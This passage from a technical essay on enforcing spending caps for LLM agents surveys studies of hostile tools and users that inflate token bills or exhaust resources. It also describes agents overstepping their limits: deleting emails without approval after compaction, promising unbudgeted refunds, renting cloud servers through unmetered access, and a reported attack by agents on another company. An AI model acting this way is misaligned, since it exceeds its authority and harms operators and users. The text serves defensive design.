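Providers give a discount on input they have processed recently. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page lists input prices for Claude Opus 5.5 of $4 per million tokens normally, $5 for tokens the provider caches, and $0.20 for tokens it reads from the cache. The input costs for the example above, and for a run ten times as long, are as follows.

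| | 20 calls | 200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens processed | 115,000 | 10,150,000 |
| Price without a cache | $0.46 | $40.60 |
| Storing new tokens | $0.05 | $0.50 |
| Reading old tokens | $0.02 | $2.01 |
| Price with a cache | $0.07 | $2.51 |

The cache makes both runs much cheaper, but it doesn't change the number of tokens processed, which still grows quadratically. With ten times as many calls, cache reads cost 96 times as much and make up most of the bill.

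A shield can't rely on the caching discount either, because by default a cached context expires after five minutes without use. A hostile tool that waits six minutes before replying can make the provider store the whole context again at $5 per million tokens instead of reading it at $0.20. The shield therefore has to reserve the price of a cache miss for each call and return any unspent amount at settlement.

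### Attacks through retained tool results

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied attackers who exploit this repeated billing. The attacker controls the output of an outside service, such as a document search, that the operator has already connected to the agent. The attacker can't change the user's task or the operator's software, and doesn't have the operator's password for the model provider. The service returns a plausible page with extra text and a request to fetch the next page. If the program keeps the page, the operator pays for it again with every later call.

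A small test with one newer model, identified as gpt-5.5, shows how padding adds up over a conversation. The agent had to read three pages of search results. When only the first page contained 400 tokens of padding, each later call had about 404 extra input tokens. When every page contained padding, the excess grew from 404 to 812 to 1,214 tokens. The agent completed the task in all eight sessions, so the user would not have noticed a problem. Removing the padding before the next call eliminated the excess.

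The main experiment had 243 runs, including ordinary sessions, on six mostly older model families such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Zhang and colleagues divided each session's total input by the input of its first call. The largest ratio was 14,293, in an attack on Mistral-Large. This ratio exaggerates the severity of attacks, because the first call was often tiny and the ratio also rises without an attacker. It is 115 in the 20-call example above, and it reached 209 in one of the study's ordinary sessions.

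Of the 69 attack sessions with a list price, 51 cost more than 10 cents and the most expensive cost $3.40. The most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost 2.5 cents, though those sessions had a different task. The total cost of an attack depended largely on how long the agent kept going, and results varied widely between models. With Llama 3.3, every run of the simplest attack ended within two turns.

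Zhang and colleagues then compared three ways of handling old tool results: keeping them in full, dropping them, and compressing them into short lists of facts. An ordinary program wrote these lists, so compression needed no extra model call. They tested two kinds of task, 12 of each, with each of two providers. In the first kind, each new result repeated the facts so far, so the agent didn't need the old ones. Keeping everything cost 21 to 36 percent more than dropping or compressing. In the second kind, the agent needed facts from earlier results. It completed only 2 of the 12 tasks with each provider when old results were dropped, but compressing them raised this to 10 with one provider and 11 with the other. The tasks were simple operations such as adding numbers or sorting a list, so a program could easily pick out the relevant facts. This would be harder with a long customer complaint.

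### Four limits and a replay

To stop the attacks, Zhang and colleagues check four limits before each new model call. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed versions. The moderate version is as follows.

| What the program limits | Moderate setting |
|---|---|
| Input size | 20,000 tokens per call and 50,000 per session |
| Growth between calls | 10,000 tokens, or 2,000 if that is more than three times the first input |
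| Tool use | 5 tool-using turns in a row, 3 tool calls per turn and 15 per session |
| Total cost | $0.10 per session |

All three versions stopped all 41 recorded attacks. The growth limit acted first in 40 of them, and its moderate version interrupted 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs. In live tests, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions, and the provider's size limit stopped the other two.

The limit on tool use worked badly for longer tasks, interrupting all 60 runs of workflows with 8 to 12 steps. Zhang and colleagues then changed it to act only when the context was also growing abnormally. This removed these interruptions, though the cost limit still stopped 7 of the 60 runs. They designed the new rule on the same workflows, so the result is weak evidence about other tasks.

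Zhang and colleagues also examined public code for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Of 95 randomly chosen repositories, 17 contained at least one of the four kinds of safeguard, one limited cost, and none had all four. However, these repositories contain tool servers and the code that carries their messages. The program that runs the agent decides what to resend to the model, as the maintainers of the protocol's Python software replied when the researchers reported the problem. The audit therefore suggests that operators can't rely on their tools to set limits, but it doesn't show how many operators set their own.

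A replay can show where the limits would have cut off a recorded attack, but not what the attacker would have sent instead. None of the six attack types in the study adjusts to the limits. Zhang and colleagues also constructed seven further sequences to test the moderate thresholds, including one that grows by 9,999 tokens per call, just below the growth limit. The four limits stopped all seven, at a cost of at most $0.105. But the researchers built and tested these sequences offline, so they didn't find out whether a real agent would follow them or whether an attacker searching for weaknesses would find a better one.

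An adaptive attacker can stay below the growth limit, so against such an attacker the limit serves only as an alarm. A limit on total cost applies to every sequence, including those nobody has recorded. The version in the study acts only after spending passes $0.10, so one sequence reached $0.105. Reserving the price of each call before making it would prevent this overshoot. The shield's guarantee would then hold against adaptive attackers too, as long as the graph's weights are correct.

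### Context length as part of the position

To get the weights right, the operator can make each position a pair (*v*, ℓ), where *v* is the stage of the task and ℓ is the number of tokens in the context. The weight of a model call then depends on ℓ, and the call leads to a position with a longer context. Every edge has a fixed weight again, so value iteration and the proof that the shield never exceeds the budget work as before.

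The graph stays finite because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, that model's window is 1,050,000 tokens. The window alone is not a useful spending limit. An agent that starts with 1,000 tokens and adds 1,700 per call can make 618 calls before the window is full. By then it has sent about 325 million input tokens, which cost over $3,000 at the uncached price of $10 per million.

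Prices can also jump as the context grows. Above 272,000 input tokens, GPT-6 Astra's price doubles for all the input and rises by half for the output. At uncached prices, 272,000 input tokens cost $2.72, and one more token raises that to $5.44. An attacker who knows this can add just enough text to exceed the threshold.

Suppose the shop's agent uses this model, and handing a complaint to a human takes one call that reads the whole conversation and writes up the case. The input for that call costs $0.50 with a context of 50,000 tokens and $6.00 with 300,000. Before the agent opens an order, the shield has to reserve enough money for a handover at the longest context the conversation could reach by the time of the handover. The threshold for the same order is therefore higher late in a long conversation.

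The graph needs only one edge for a tool's result, even though the result could be almost any length. When the shield reserves the uncached price, a longer context never makes a later call cheaper, so Player 2's worst-case move is the longest result the program accepts. The operator has to set this maximum, since otherwise a single result could fill the context window.

Counting every token separately gives 1,050,001 possible lengths, or about 105 million positions with 100 stages. The operator can reduce this number by rounding lengths up to the next multiple of a larger step, but the shield then reserves too much. Suppose the context has 100,000 tokens, the agent must make five more calls to finish properly, and each call adds at most 1,700 tokens. The shield has to reserve the following amounts for the input.

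| Step | Possible lengths | Positions with 100 stages | Reserved for five calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 1,050,001 | 105,000,100 | $5.17 |
| 1,000 tokens | 1,051 | 105,100 | $5.20 |
| 10,000 tokens | 106 | 10,600 | $6.00 |
| 50,000 tokens | 22 | 2,200 | $13.00 |

Rounding errors add up because the calculation rounds the context up again after every call. With steps of 50,000 tokens, it treats the five calls as having 100,000, 150,000, 200,000, 250,000 and 300,000 tokens, and so counts the last one as crossing the price jump. An agent with $6 left could finish with any of the three smaller steps, but a shield with the largest step would block the action that leads to these calls. A step of 1,000 tokens seems a good choice here, since it makes the graph 1,000 times smaller and adds only 3 cents.

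The shield needs little extra memory while the agent runs. Storing a conversation length of up to 1,050,000 takes 21 bits, and the shield can measure the length again from the next request. It can ignore the text's content because the price depends only on length and the game accounts for any allowed action the agent may choose.

If the agent can stop at any time without using more of its budget, the operator still needs only a counter, not this larger graph. A growing context then makes the run end sooner, but it can't make the agent exceed its budget.

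### Making the agent shorten its history

The program around the model builds every request, so it can also shorten the context (compaction). In the game, this is a move by player 1 from (*v*, ℓ) to the same stage with a smaller ℓ. The shield can require compaction by blocking every other model call until the program has shortened the context. In the example with five remaining calls, compaction greatly reduces the balance the agent needs.

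| What the program does first | Price of doing it | Input for five calls | Balance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all 100,000 tokens | $0 | $5.17 | $5.17 |
| Has the model write a 10,000-token summary | $1.50 | $0.67 | $2.17 |
| Deletes old tool results, leaving 20,000 tokens | $0 | $1.17 | $1.17 |

With a balance of $3, the shield must require one of the two shorter versions. With $2, only deletion is affordable, because the model has to read the whole context to summarise it. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which summarising 800,000 tokens costs $13. An agent that waits too long may therefore be unable to afford the summary that would have saved it money. Value iteration accounts for this by raising the thresholds of actions that make the context longer.

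Shortening the context saves less money if the old version was cached, because the provider has to process the new version from the first changed token onward. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, summarizing a fully cached context from 100,000 tokens down to 10,000 pays for itself only after about eight more calls, compared with two without caching.

Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Savings*, measured this difference in nearly 35,000 runs of coding agents. When Qwen3.5 worked on a set of software repairs, deleting old tool results once the context passed a threshold reduced tokens by 43 percent but estimated input cost by only 29 percent. The agent solved 53.7 percent of the tasks, about the same as the 53.0 percent it solved with the full history. Summarising the whole history saved a similar number of tokens, but success fell to 42 percent. The best method differed between models,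 so an operator should test the options before letting the shield impose one.

An energy game tracks only the balance, so it doesn't distinguish a harmless deletion from one that ruins the task. No summary can preserve everything. Tirmazi and colleagues model compaction as a game in which an opponent asks a question after the summary is finished. A summary needs at least *n* bits to guarantee a correct answer to any of *n* unrelated yes-or-no questions. In a test with a list of 15,000 items, Anthropic's compaction service did little better than guessing when asked whether particular items had been on it.

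Instructions about what not to do are especially easy to lose. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) looked at summaries from 44 real coding sessions. The summaries omitted 6 percent of users' feature requirements, but 37 percent of their instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out the features from its files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

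In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait. In wider tests, summaries kept only 17 percent of such instructions on average. Storing the instructions separately and adding them back after each summary raised this to over 90 percent.

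A shield that requires compaction should also restate the user's instructions and the facts it already tracks, such as an order number or whether the customer sent a photo, in the shortened context. This text adds to the cost of every call, so the shield has to count it in that context's length. The spending cap doesn't need to be restated, because the balance is in the ledger and compaction changes only what the model reads.

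## What a cap saves and what it costs under attack

A ledger and a shield guarantee that an agent never spends more than its cap, but not that it spends the money on its task. An attacker can still use up the budget, and the agent then has to stop before finishing its work.

### How large the attacks are

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a tool server that turns hostile. The user still gets the right answer, but only after the agent has called the server several times and written long filler in each call. The model treats these calls as steps of a normal procedure.

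Zhou and colleagues tested six language models on 464 simple tasks that needed one tool each. Under attack, Mistral Large had the largest increase in output, from an average of 87 tokens per task to 57,255, or 658 times as many. The smallest increase was about 65-fold. These ratios are high partly because the ordinary runs are short. At $15 per million output tokens, 57,255 tokens cost 86 cents. In 76 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the model and the set of tasks, the attack lengthened the run and the agent still succeeded. Without the attack, the agents completed 84 to 100 percent of tasks.

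Each call in these tests had an output limit of 16,384 tokens, but six calls could still produce 98,304. Monitors that read the whole run flagged fewer than 3 percent of the attacks. Other work on the same machine ran at about half its normal speed.

Zhou and colleagues also tried capping the tokens and tool calls in a session. The caps limited how much an attack could consume, but with most models the attack still succeeded and used as much of the allowance as possible. An attack counted as successful only if the agent also finished its task, so these results apply to attackers who want to stay unnoticed. If being noticed doesn't matter, an attacker can withhold the answer altogether.

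Users can also attack an agent. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues built AgentDoS, a program that writes ordinary-looking requests and refines them until an agent runs out of memory or disc space. It found 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents. Luo and colleagues gave each agent only the minimum hardware it needed, often 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disc space, so a larger server would take longer to run out.

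One of these agents stopped each download after 30 seconds, which allowed roughly 300 MB, and limited the number of turns per session. But it never deleted the files, and anyone could open a new session. At 300 MB each, 34 downloads exceed 10 GB. Nothing tracked the total across downloads and sessions.

### From lost money to lost service

Suppose the agent in the earlier shop examples has a cap of 12 and serves one customer after another. The first customer disputes an order and gets a refund, which leaves 6 units. The second does the same, which leaves 0. The agent has stayed within its cap, but it can't open an order for the third customer, who would have paid.

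The cap stops the operator's loss at 12 units, but it also closes the shop early, so the third customer doesn't get the order. Luo and colleagues describe a version of the attack in which the attacker uses up almost all of a shared resource and leaves. The next honest user then triggers the failure and appears to have caused it.

A separate cap on each conversation limits the damage. If each conversation may use at most $0.50 and the shop at most $100 a day, one conversation can use only 0.5% of the day's budget. But someone who opens 200 conversations can still use up the day's budget and close the shop, so the operator also has to make it hard to open conversations in bulk.

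Raising the cap can't guarantee that a task gets done. If the task depends on a tool the attacker controls, the attacker can keep it from ever returning a useful answer. In the game, player 2 then has a strategy that keeps play away from the goal whatever the balance. The operator can only limit how much of the budget one bad tool can use up, and give the agent another chance in case the interference stops.

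### Budgets that an attacker can't renew

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen and colleagues built a system along these lines. Before a run starts, a trusted program called the host loads a fixed, loop-free graph of subtasks. Each subtask has a list of allowed tools, a completion test, and links to the subtasks that must come first. The agent may plan as it likes within a subtask, but it can't add subtasks or change the links.

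The host decides whether a subtask is complete by checking the company's own records, such as the status of an order, so a tool result that contains the word "completed" doesn't unlock anything. When a subtask is complete, the host replaces the conversation with a short list of facts and remaining duties. It writes the list by fixed rules, without a model call, so text that an attacker planted in one subtask doesn't inflate the next.

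Each subtask gets a token budget only once. Retrying, restarting, replanning or renaming the subtask doesn't renew the budget. The host therefore needs to store one bit per subtask, in addition to the balances, to record whether the subtask has received its budget.

The system reserves the maximum for each model call and settles afterward. Its ledger divides the cap H into five parts:

H = spent + reserved for current calls + left in subtask budgets + unassigned + recovery pool.

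Tokens only move between parts, so the total never changes and spending can't exceed H. Suppose the cap is 1,000 units, with 100 in the recovery pool.

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Subtask budgets | Unassigned | Recovery pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 100 |
| A subtask gets 200 units | 0 | 0 | 200 | 700 | 100 |
| The host reserves 30 for a call | 0 | 30 | 170 | 700 | 100 |
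| The call uses 12 | 12 | 0 | 188 | 700 | 100 |

A hostile tool in this subtask can use up at most its 200 units and the 100 in the recovery pool. The other 700 remain for subtasks that don't depend on it.

The recovery pool is reserved for retries. If a subtask runs out of tokens, repeats itself without progress or meets a temporary fault, the host may restart it with a clean context that contains only verified facts. The pool is 10 percent of the cap, and a run gets at most three attempts. Nothing refills the pool, because an attacker would have a reason to cause interruptions if they added to the budget.

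### The required credit is a minimum initial credit

To decide how large a subtask's budget should be, Chen and colleagues look at completed runs without an attacker. Suppose a subtask took *m* calls, and call *j* reserved qⱼ tokens and used cⱼ. The credit it required is the larger of the total, c₁ + … + cₘ, and the highest value of

c₁ + … + cⱼ₋₁ + qⱼ

over all calls *j*. The second quantity is what the earlier calls used plus what the next one has to reserve.

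This is the minimum initial credit of an energy game in which the graph is a single path. Each call is again a reservation of weight −qⱼ followed by a refund of weight qⱼ − cⱼ. If f(*j*) is the credit needed before call *j*, the rule for value iteration gives

f(*j*) = max(qⱼ, cⱼ + f(*j* + 1)),  with f(*m* + 1) = 0.

Working backward from the last call gives the same number as the formula. (The total is never the deciding term, because the last call reserves at least as much as it uses.) Take three calls, in thousands of tokens:

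| Call | Reserved | Used | Credit needed before the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | max(8, 3 + 14) = 17 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | max(9, 4 + 10) = 14 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | max(10, 2 + 0) = 10 |

The run uses only 9,000 tokens, but the agent needs 17,000 to complete it.

On a single path neither player has a choice, so the formula gives the credit needed for one past run, not for the worst case. Chen and colleagues therefore use statistics to choose a credit value. They take the largest credit any subtask needed in each training task and find a value that covers 95 percent of the tasks. They then adjust this value using tasks left out of the fit and add 2 percent. They acknowledge that this gives no firm guarantee of coverage.

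The adjustment also seems hard to reconcile with the paper's results. It treats an unfinished training task as needing infinite credit. The banking domain has 58 training tasks, so its budget is finite only if at most one was unfinished. In the tests, however, the agents completed only about half of the banking tasks. Either they completed a far larger share of the training tasks, or the budgets didn't come from this rule alone. The guarantee that spending stays below H doesn't depend on this estimate, but the chance of finishing a task does.

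### What the tests found

Chen and colleagues tested the system on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to serve a simulated user. They used 127 test tasks covering airlines, shops, telecoms, banking and a small practice domain. The baseline agent had the same model and task graph but lacked the budgets, completion checks and recovery pool.

The first of three attacks added 128 KiB of junk text to the conversation after a tool call, up to four times per task. The second padded a single tool result with up to 512 KiB. The third replaced up to four tool results with false timeout errors. The strongest version of each attack gave these averages per task with the model Qwen3.8-Flash.

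| Attack | Tokens, baseline | Tokens, with budgets | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | None |
| Repeated junk text | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| One very large result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −3 points |
| False errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

The budgets saved the most tokens when results were very large. The baseline's token use rose steeply as the padding grew, while the protected agent's stayed between 201,400 and 219,300 at every size. Token use fell similarly with a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from about 720,000 to 186,000. Without an attack, the system used almost no extra tokens and completed almost as many tasks.

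Under the repeated junk text attack, the cap reduced the share of tasks the agent completed to 43 percent, from 57 percent for the baseline. Total tokens divided by completed tasks came to about 495,000 with the budgets and 482,000 without them. The budgets lowered total token use, but the number of completed tasks fell by about the same proportion. The other two differences in success rate are too small to interpret, since 5 percentage points on 127 tasks is about six tasks.

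These figures understate how much the recovery pool matters. Chen and colleagues also ran the system without the pool and averaged the results over all strengths of each attack.

| Attack | Success without recovery | Success with recovery | Share of the pool used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated junk text | 21% | 58% | 39% |
| One very large result | 23% | 64% | 19% |
| False errors | 31% | 55% | 32% |

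With budgets alone, the agent completed less than a third of its tasks. The baseline completed 57 percent even under the strongest dose of junk text, so strict budgets harmed the service more than that attack did. Recovery undid most of this harm and used less than 4 percent of the cap, since the recovery pool is a tenth of the cap and the agents used at most 39 percent of the pool.

However, the recovery figures are probably too optimistic for a persistent attacker, because the attacks in these tests were brief. The padding attack occurred once per task, so the restarted subtask was not padded again. The other two attacks occurred at most four times. A real attacker who controls a tool can interfere with every restart, and the host gives up after three attempts. The figures fit a tool that is hostile or broken for a short time.

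### A hostile customer is still untested

All three attacks work through tools. In τ²-bench, both agents had the same simulated user, whose goal was to get the task done. The tests did not include a customer who tries to keep the agent busy by changing orders, disputing charges and asking for everything again.

*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) notes that users simulated by language models tend to be overly cooperative. Budgets based on conversations with them may be too small even for real customers who are difficult but not malicious.

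Several benchmarks do have difficult or hostile users, but for other purposes. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a model playing the user writes each message in response to the agent's last one and changes its approach after a refusal. *FraudBench* (2026) has a caller who tries to get a banking agent to do something unsafe. The users in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) keep their original goal and only make the conversation harder.

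*TACT-Bench* (2026) suggests that the design of the conversation matters a great deal. Its attack scored 26.8 percent against Claude Opus 4.8 on the benchmark's measure of attack strength, compared with 14.5 percent for the strongest comparison attack. The TACT-Bench attack aimed to make the agent fail, not to run up its bill.

Research on long outputs comes closer to the question of cost. *NaturalSloth* (Chen, Li and colleagues) found that ordinary-looking instructions for pointless tasks can make a model write far too much. *ThinkTrap* (Li, 2026) reports that a single prompt can nearly halt a service, even under strict limits on the number of requests. Both papers studied the model or the service that runs it, rather than an agent with a capped budget.

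A correct shield enforces the cap even against a hostile customer, but the game doesn't show how many honest customers still get served. A useful test would have honest and hostile customers share a daily budget, and count the honest customers' completed orders as the number of hostile ones rises.

### An attacker with a budget of its own

In the both-bounded energy games of Kupferman and Shamash Halevy, player 2 has a balance too, and player 1 also wins if player 2 runs out first. If one move takes both balances below zero, the player who made the move loses.

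A limit on the attacker's means can make an impossible task possible. Take the shop that no cap could protect, whose agent may neither stop nor hand over a complaint and loses 6 units with each dispute. Now suppose each dispute also costs the user 1 unit that never comes back, and the user has A units. After A disputes, the user can no longer afford another, so the shop needs at most

6·A + 2

units, where the last 2 pay for opening one more order. Against a user with 10 units, a cap of 62 is enough.

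The gain depends on the attacker taking a net loss from the attack. If a refund returns more than the user spent on the dispute, the user's balance rises with every lap and the limit disappears. The operator also has to know A. If the attacker turns out to have 20 units, the shop needs 122, so a cap of 62 fails.

The evidence suggests that attacks cost little. Searching for vulnerabilities with AgentDoS cost an average of about $44 in model calls per agent, and Luo and colleagues needed only ordinary requests to exploit the ones it found. Li describes the cost of the ThinkTrap attack as negligible. Requiring a deposit on each order would be more reliable than guessing the attacker's wealth, because it would change the attacker's costs.

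No algorithm can determine the winner of every such game once either side has two balances. Kupferman and Shamash Halevy prove this by making the game imitate a two-counter machine, a simple program that can add 1 to either of two counters, subtract 1, and test whether a counter is zero. No algorithm can tell for every such program whether it halts.

In the imitation, player 2's two balances hold the counters *x* and *y*, and player 1's single balance holds *x* + *y*. Adding and subtracting are simple, because each instruction changes both players' balances together. Testing for zero is harder, because a player can't tell from taking an edge whether a balance is zero. The proof lets player 2 claim that *x* = 0 and player 1 accept or challenge the claim. A challenge starts a loop that subtracts 1 from both player 1's balance and player 2's *y* on every lap.

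- If the claim is false, player 1 has *x* + *y* units and player 2 has only *y*, so player 2 runs out first.
- If the claim is true, both have *y* units and run out on the same lap. Player 1 made the move, so player 1 loses.

Neither player can gain by lying or by challenging a true claim, so good play follows the program step by step. The halt instruction leads to a loop that drains player 1, so player 2 wins exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that found the winner would therefore also solve the halting problem.

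The same situation arises when an agent has one budget, an attacker has two, such as money and a supply of accounts, and these balances can grow without limit. A fixed cap on an agent that only spends rules this out.

Testing also becomes less conclusive. If player 2 can win, a strategy with finite memory is enough, but no computable formula gives the amount of memory it needs in advance. So a tester who has tried every attack up to a given complexity can't rule out a more complex one that succeeds. If both sides have to use finite memory, in some games neither can force a win.

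### Shields that treat the environment as random

Another way to weaken the opponent is to replace its choices with fixed probabilities, as Ajdarów and colleagues do for the surroundings of the battery-powered agents described earlier.

They tested their shield with a planning program on three kinds of problem: a small puzzle about a tiger behind a door, an underwater vehicle on grids of different sizes, and an electric car in Manhattan. The shielded program never ran out of the resource. Each row below covers 100 runs per program, or 1,000 for the puzzle.

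| Problem | Never ran out, without shield | Reached the goal, without shield | Reached the goal, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger puzzle, unreliable clues | 86.8% | 48.5% | 57.3% |
| Underwater vehicle, 8 × 8 grid | 61% | 60% | 98% |
| Underwater vehicle, 20 × 20 grid | 6% | 5% | 87% |
| Electric car in Manhattan | 99% | 56% | 50% |

On the grids, the shield helped the vehicle finish by keeping its battery from running out. In Manhattan, it appears to have hindered the car. Ajdarów and colleagues explain that the unshielded car takes a quick route that the shield forbids because it carries a small risk of running out. With 100 runs each, the 6-point difference could also be chance.

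This shield's two guarantees depend on the probabilities to different degrees. Its thresholds cover every outcome that has any chance of happening, so the agent won't run out of its resource even if an opponent picks the outcomes. For the goal, the shield only keeps the agent in situations from which it can still succeed with probability 1, and a plan for doing so may rely on retrying until a favorable outcome occurs.

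Suppose a tool times out at random half the time, and the budget covers ten attempts. All ten fail in about one run in 1,024. An attacker who controls the tool can make all ten fail in every run. Measuring the tool's reliability beforehand doesn't help, because the attacker can let it behave normally until the operator has finished measuring.

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) goes further and limits only the average cost. Its shield learns the costs from experience and adjusts how often the agent takes risky actions to keep the expected cost below a threshold. In the paper's example, the best policy that counts as safe includes individual runs whose cost exceeds the threshold. A conventional shield would block the risky action entirely, and the agent would lose the reward for it.

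Budgeting by the average can be good enough for a company that runs thousands of independent tasks. If a tool costs $2 half of the time and nothing otherwise, 1,000 calls cost $1,000, give or take about $30. An attacker who can choose the price makes every call cost $2, which raises the bill to $2,000. The calls are no longer independent, so making more of them doesn't bring the average cost per call closer to the expected $1. The learned estimate doesn't protect the company either, because it describes the tool's behaviour before the attack.

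Probabilities are still useful for dividing a budget among subtasks, as Chen and colleagues do. If the estimate for a subtask is too low, the subtask stops early and needs the recovery pool. If it is too high, a hostile tool can waste more of the budget before the host steps in. Total use stays within H in both cases.

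## Agents that create new actions, sub-agents and obligations

Every guarantee so far covers only the graph that the operator solved before the run. The operator can account for prices that vary or grow by putting their upper bounds on the edges. But an LLM agent can write a program, start another agent or promise something to a customer, and each of these can lead to charges that no edge represents. The balance can then fall below zero even though the shield applies its thresholds correctly.

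### One missing edge

For example, suppose the shop agent is at D with a balance of 3, just enough to open an order. It writes to the customer that anyone whose goods arrive damaged will get a double refund. The graph has no edge for writing a sentence, so the shield deducts nothing. Opening the order uses 2 units and leaves 1 at O. The customer then claims the double refund, and the shop pays the 8 units from the same budget, leaving a balance of 1 − 8 = −7.

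The induction behind the guarantee fails only at the step for player 2's positions, which relies on the balance meeting the threshold of every move player 2 could make. O's minimum initial credit of 1 unit meets the thresholds for paying and disputing. But the promise adds a third move, from O back to D, with weight −8 and threshold 8, so nothing guarantees the balance at the next position.

An operator who had foreseen the promise could have added it to the graph as a second way of opening an order. The user's position following the promise needs 8 units, so the action's threshold is 2 + 8 = 10, and the shield would have blocked it at a balance of 3.

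Some missing edges do no harm. If player 2 gets a new move of weight *w* from *u* to *v*, the old thresholds stay valid as long as

f(*v*) − *w* ≤ f(*u*).

A new action for player 1 is also harmless if the shield blocks every action it doesn't recognise. The only effect is that the agent can't use the new action. But an action that the shield can't block, such as the promise, counts as a move of player 2, even though the agent takes it.

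### Spending that the ledger doesn't record

After the double refund, the ledger shows −7, so the shield allows no more orders. But an agent that spends through a channel the ledger doesn't record can keep spending for much longer.

Suppose the shop agent is allowed to run short programs to analyse its orders. The graph gives this action a weight of 0 because the shop already owns the computer. But the computer stores a password for the company's cloud account. On Friday evening the agent runs a program that rents ten servers at $2 an hour each. After 60 hours the company owes $1,200, but the ledger still shows the full balance. Better thresholds wouldn't help, because the shield would compare them with a balance that leaves out the debt.

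"Run a program" is a single edge in the graph, but it covers everything a program on that computer can do. The same is true of a web browser logged in to a supplier's site.

An operator who meters only the obvious channel can also miss others. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of them the agent's token costs match or exceed the day's revenue. A meter on supplier purchases would not record those token costs. Other costs arrive long after the run, and no meter records them. For example, California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over an alleged attack by 700 of its agents on the AI company Hugging Face, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026).

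### Sub-agents that call sub-agents

Delegation can make the graph itself infinite if each sub-agent may call another without limit. A fixed number of levels still fits in a finite graph. For example, Fortune (2026) describes shops and cafés set up by the company Andon Labs, each run by a lead AI agent with one level of sub-agents for procurement, customers and logistics.

Suppose the shop agent asks a sub-agent to investigate a complaint. The investigator asks another sub-agent to check with the supplier, and that one asks a fourth agent to translate the supplier's reply. Three callers are now waiting, and each will need 1 unit to write up its findings once it has an answer. The shield therefore has to keep 3 units in reserve, and it would have to keep 300 if 300 callers were waiting.

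The position must therefore include every waiting caller and the point where it will resume. The last caller to start waiting is the first to resume, so this record is a stack. If its depth is unlimited, there are infinitely many possible stacks, so value iteration can't finish even one round.

(A budget that needs only a counter avoids this problem, because the minimum initial credit is then 0 at every depth.)

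*Infinite-State Energy Games* distinguishes pushdown graphs from one-counter graphs. The stack in a pushdown graph can hold different kinds of entry, such as "resume the investigation" and "resume the supplier check". All entries in a one-counter graph are alike, so the position records only how many there are.

With one budget on a one-counter graph, an algorithm can decide whether a given starting balance is enough. It runs two searches in parallel. One looks for a description of all the winning combinations of counter and balance, which simple formulas about addition can always express. The other plays out every possible sequence of moves, looking for a forced loss. One of the two must eventually succeed. No algorithm can decide the question with two budgets on a one-counter graph, or with even one budget on a pushdown graph. The proofs make the game simulate a counter machine, like the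 one used for attackers with two budgets.

These results assume that the balance can grow without limit, so they are less discouraging for a spending cap. If the balance has a maximum, the operator can make it part of the stage of the task, as in the expanded graph. The result is a game on a pushdown graph with no weights, in which player 1 has to avoid a failure position. Such games are EXPTIME-complete, so an algorithm can solve them even when nesting is unlimited, though it may need exponential time. The shield then has to remember the stack as well as the balance. With five possible resume points, the stack takes 3 bits per waiting caller.

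### What viability games add

Sağlam and Zetzsche (2026), in *Infinite-state games with energy objectives beyond counters*, ask whether changing the rules makes more of these games solvable. In the 2014 games, a player can't remove a stack entry that isn't there, but can overspend the balance, in which case player 1 loses. Sağlam and Zetzsche apply the overspending rule to every instruction and call the result a viability game. The players may add or remove entries and change counters at any time, and player 1 loses as soon as one of these moves is illegal.

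This makes one useful kind of system solvable. Each open call has its own tallies, which may go above or below zero, and a call may end only when all its tallies are exactly zero. For example, a sub-agent might have to account for all the cash and stock it took from its caller before it reports back. An algorithm can decide in exponential time whether player 1 can keep to this rule forever, at any call depth. Under the ordinary rules, with two tallies per call, no algorithm can decide even whether player 1 can keep play going.

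But the viability game becomes undecidable again if one of the two tallies may never fall below zero, and a budget is such a tally. Sağlam and Zetzsche also show that the undecidable pushdown games of 2014 translate into viability games, so the new rules don't make those games decidable. Viability games can check that sub-agents settle their accounts with their callers, but a budget still needs a maximum balance or a limit on depth.

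### How large the graph is with a depth limit

A depth limit is the simpler of the two. Suppose the task has |V| stages, a caller can resume at any of *k* points, and at most *d* callers may wait at once. The number of positions is

|V| · (1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ᵈ).

With 100 stages, this gives the following sizes.

| Most callers waiting | Positions with one resume point | Positions with five resume points |
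|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 600 |
| 3 | 400 | 15,600 |
| 5 | 600 | 390,600 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 1.2 billion |

Value iteration can probably handle every entry except the last. The shield enforces the depth limit by blocking any call that would exceed it. This works only if agents can't start sub-agents another way, such as through a program of their own.

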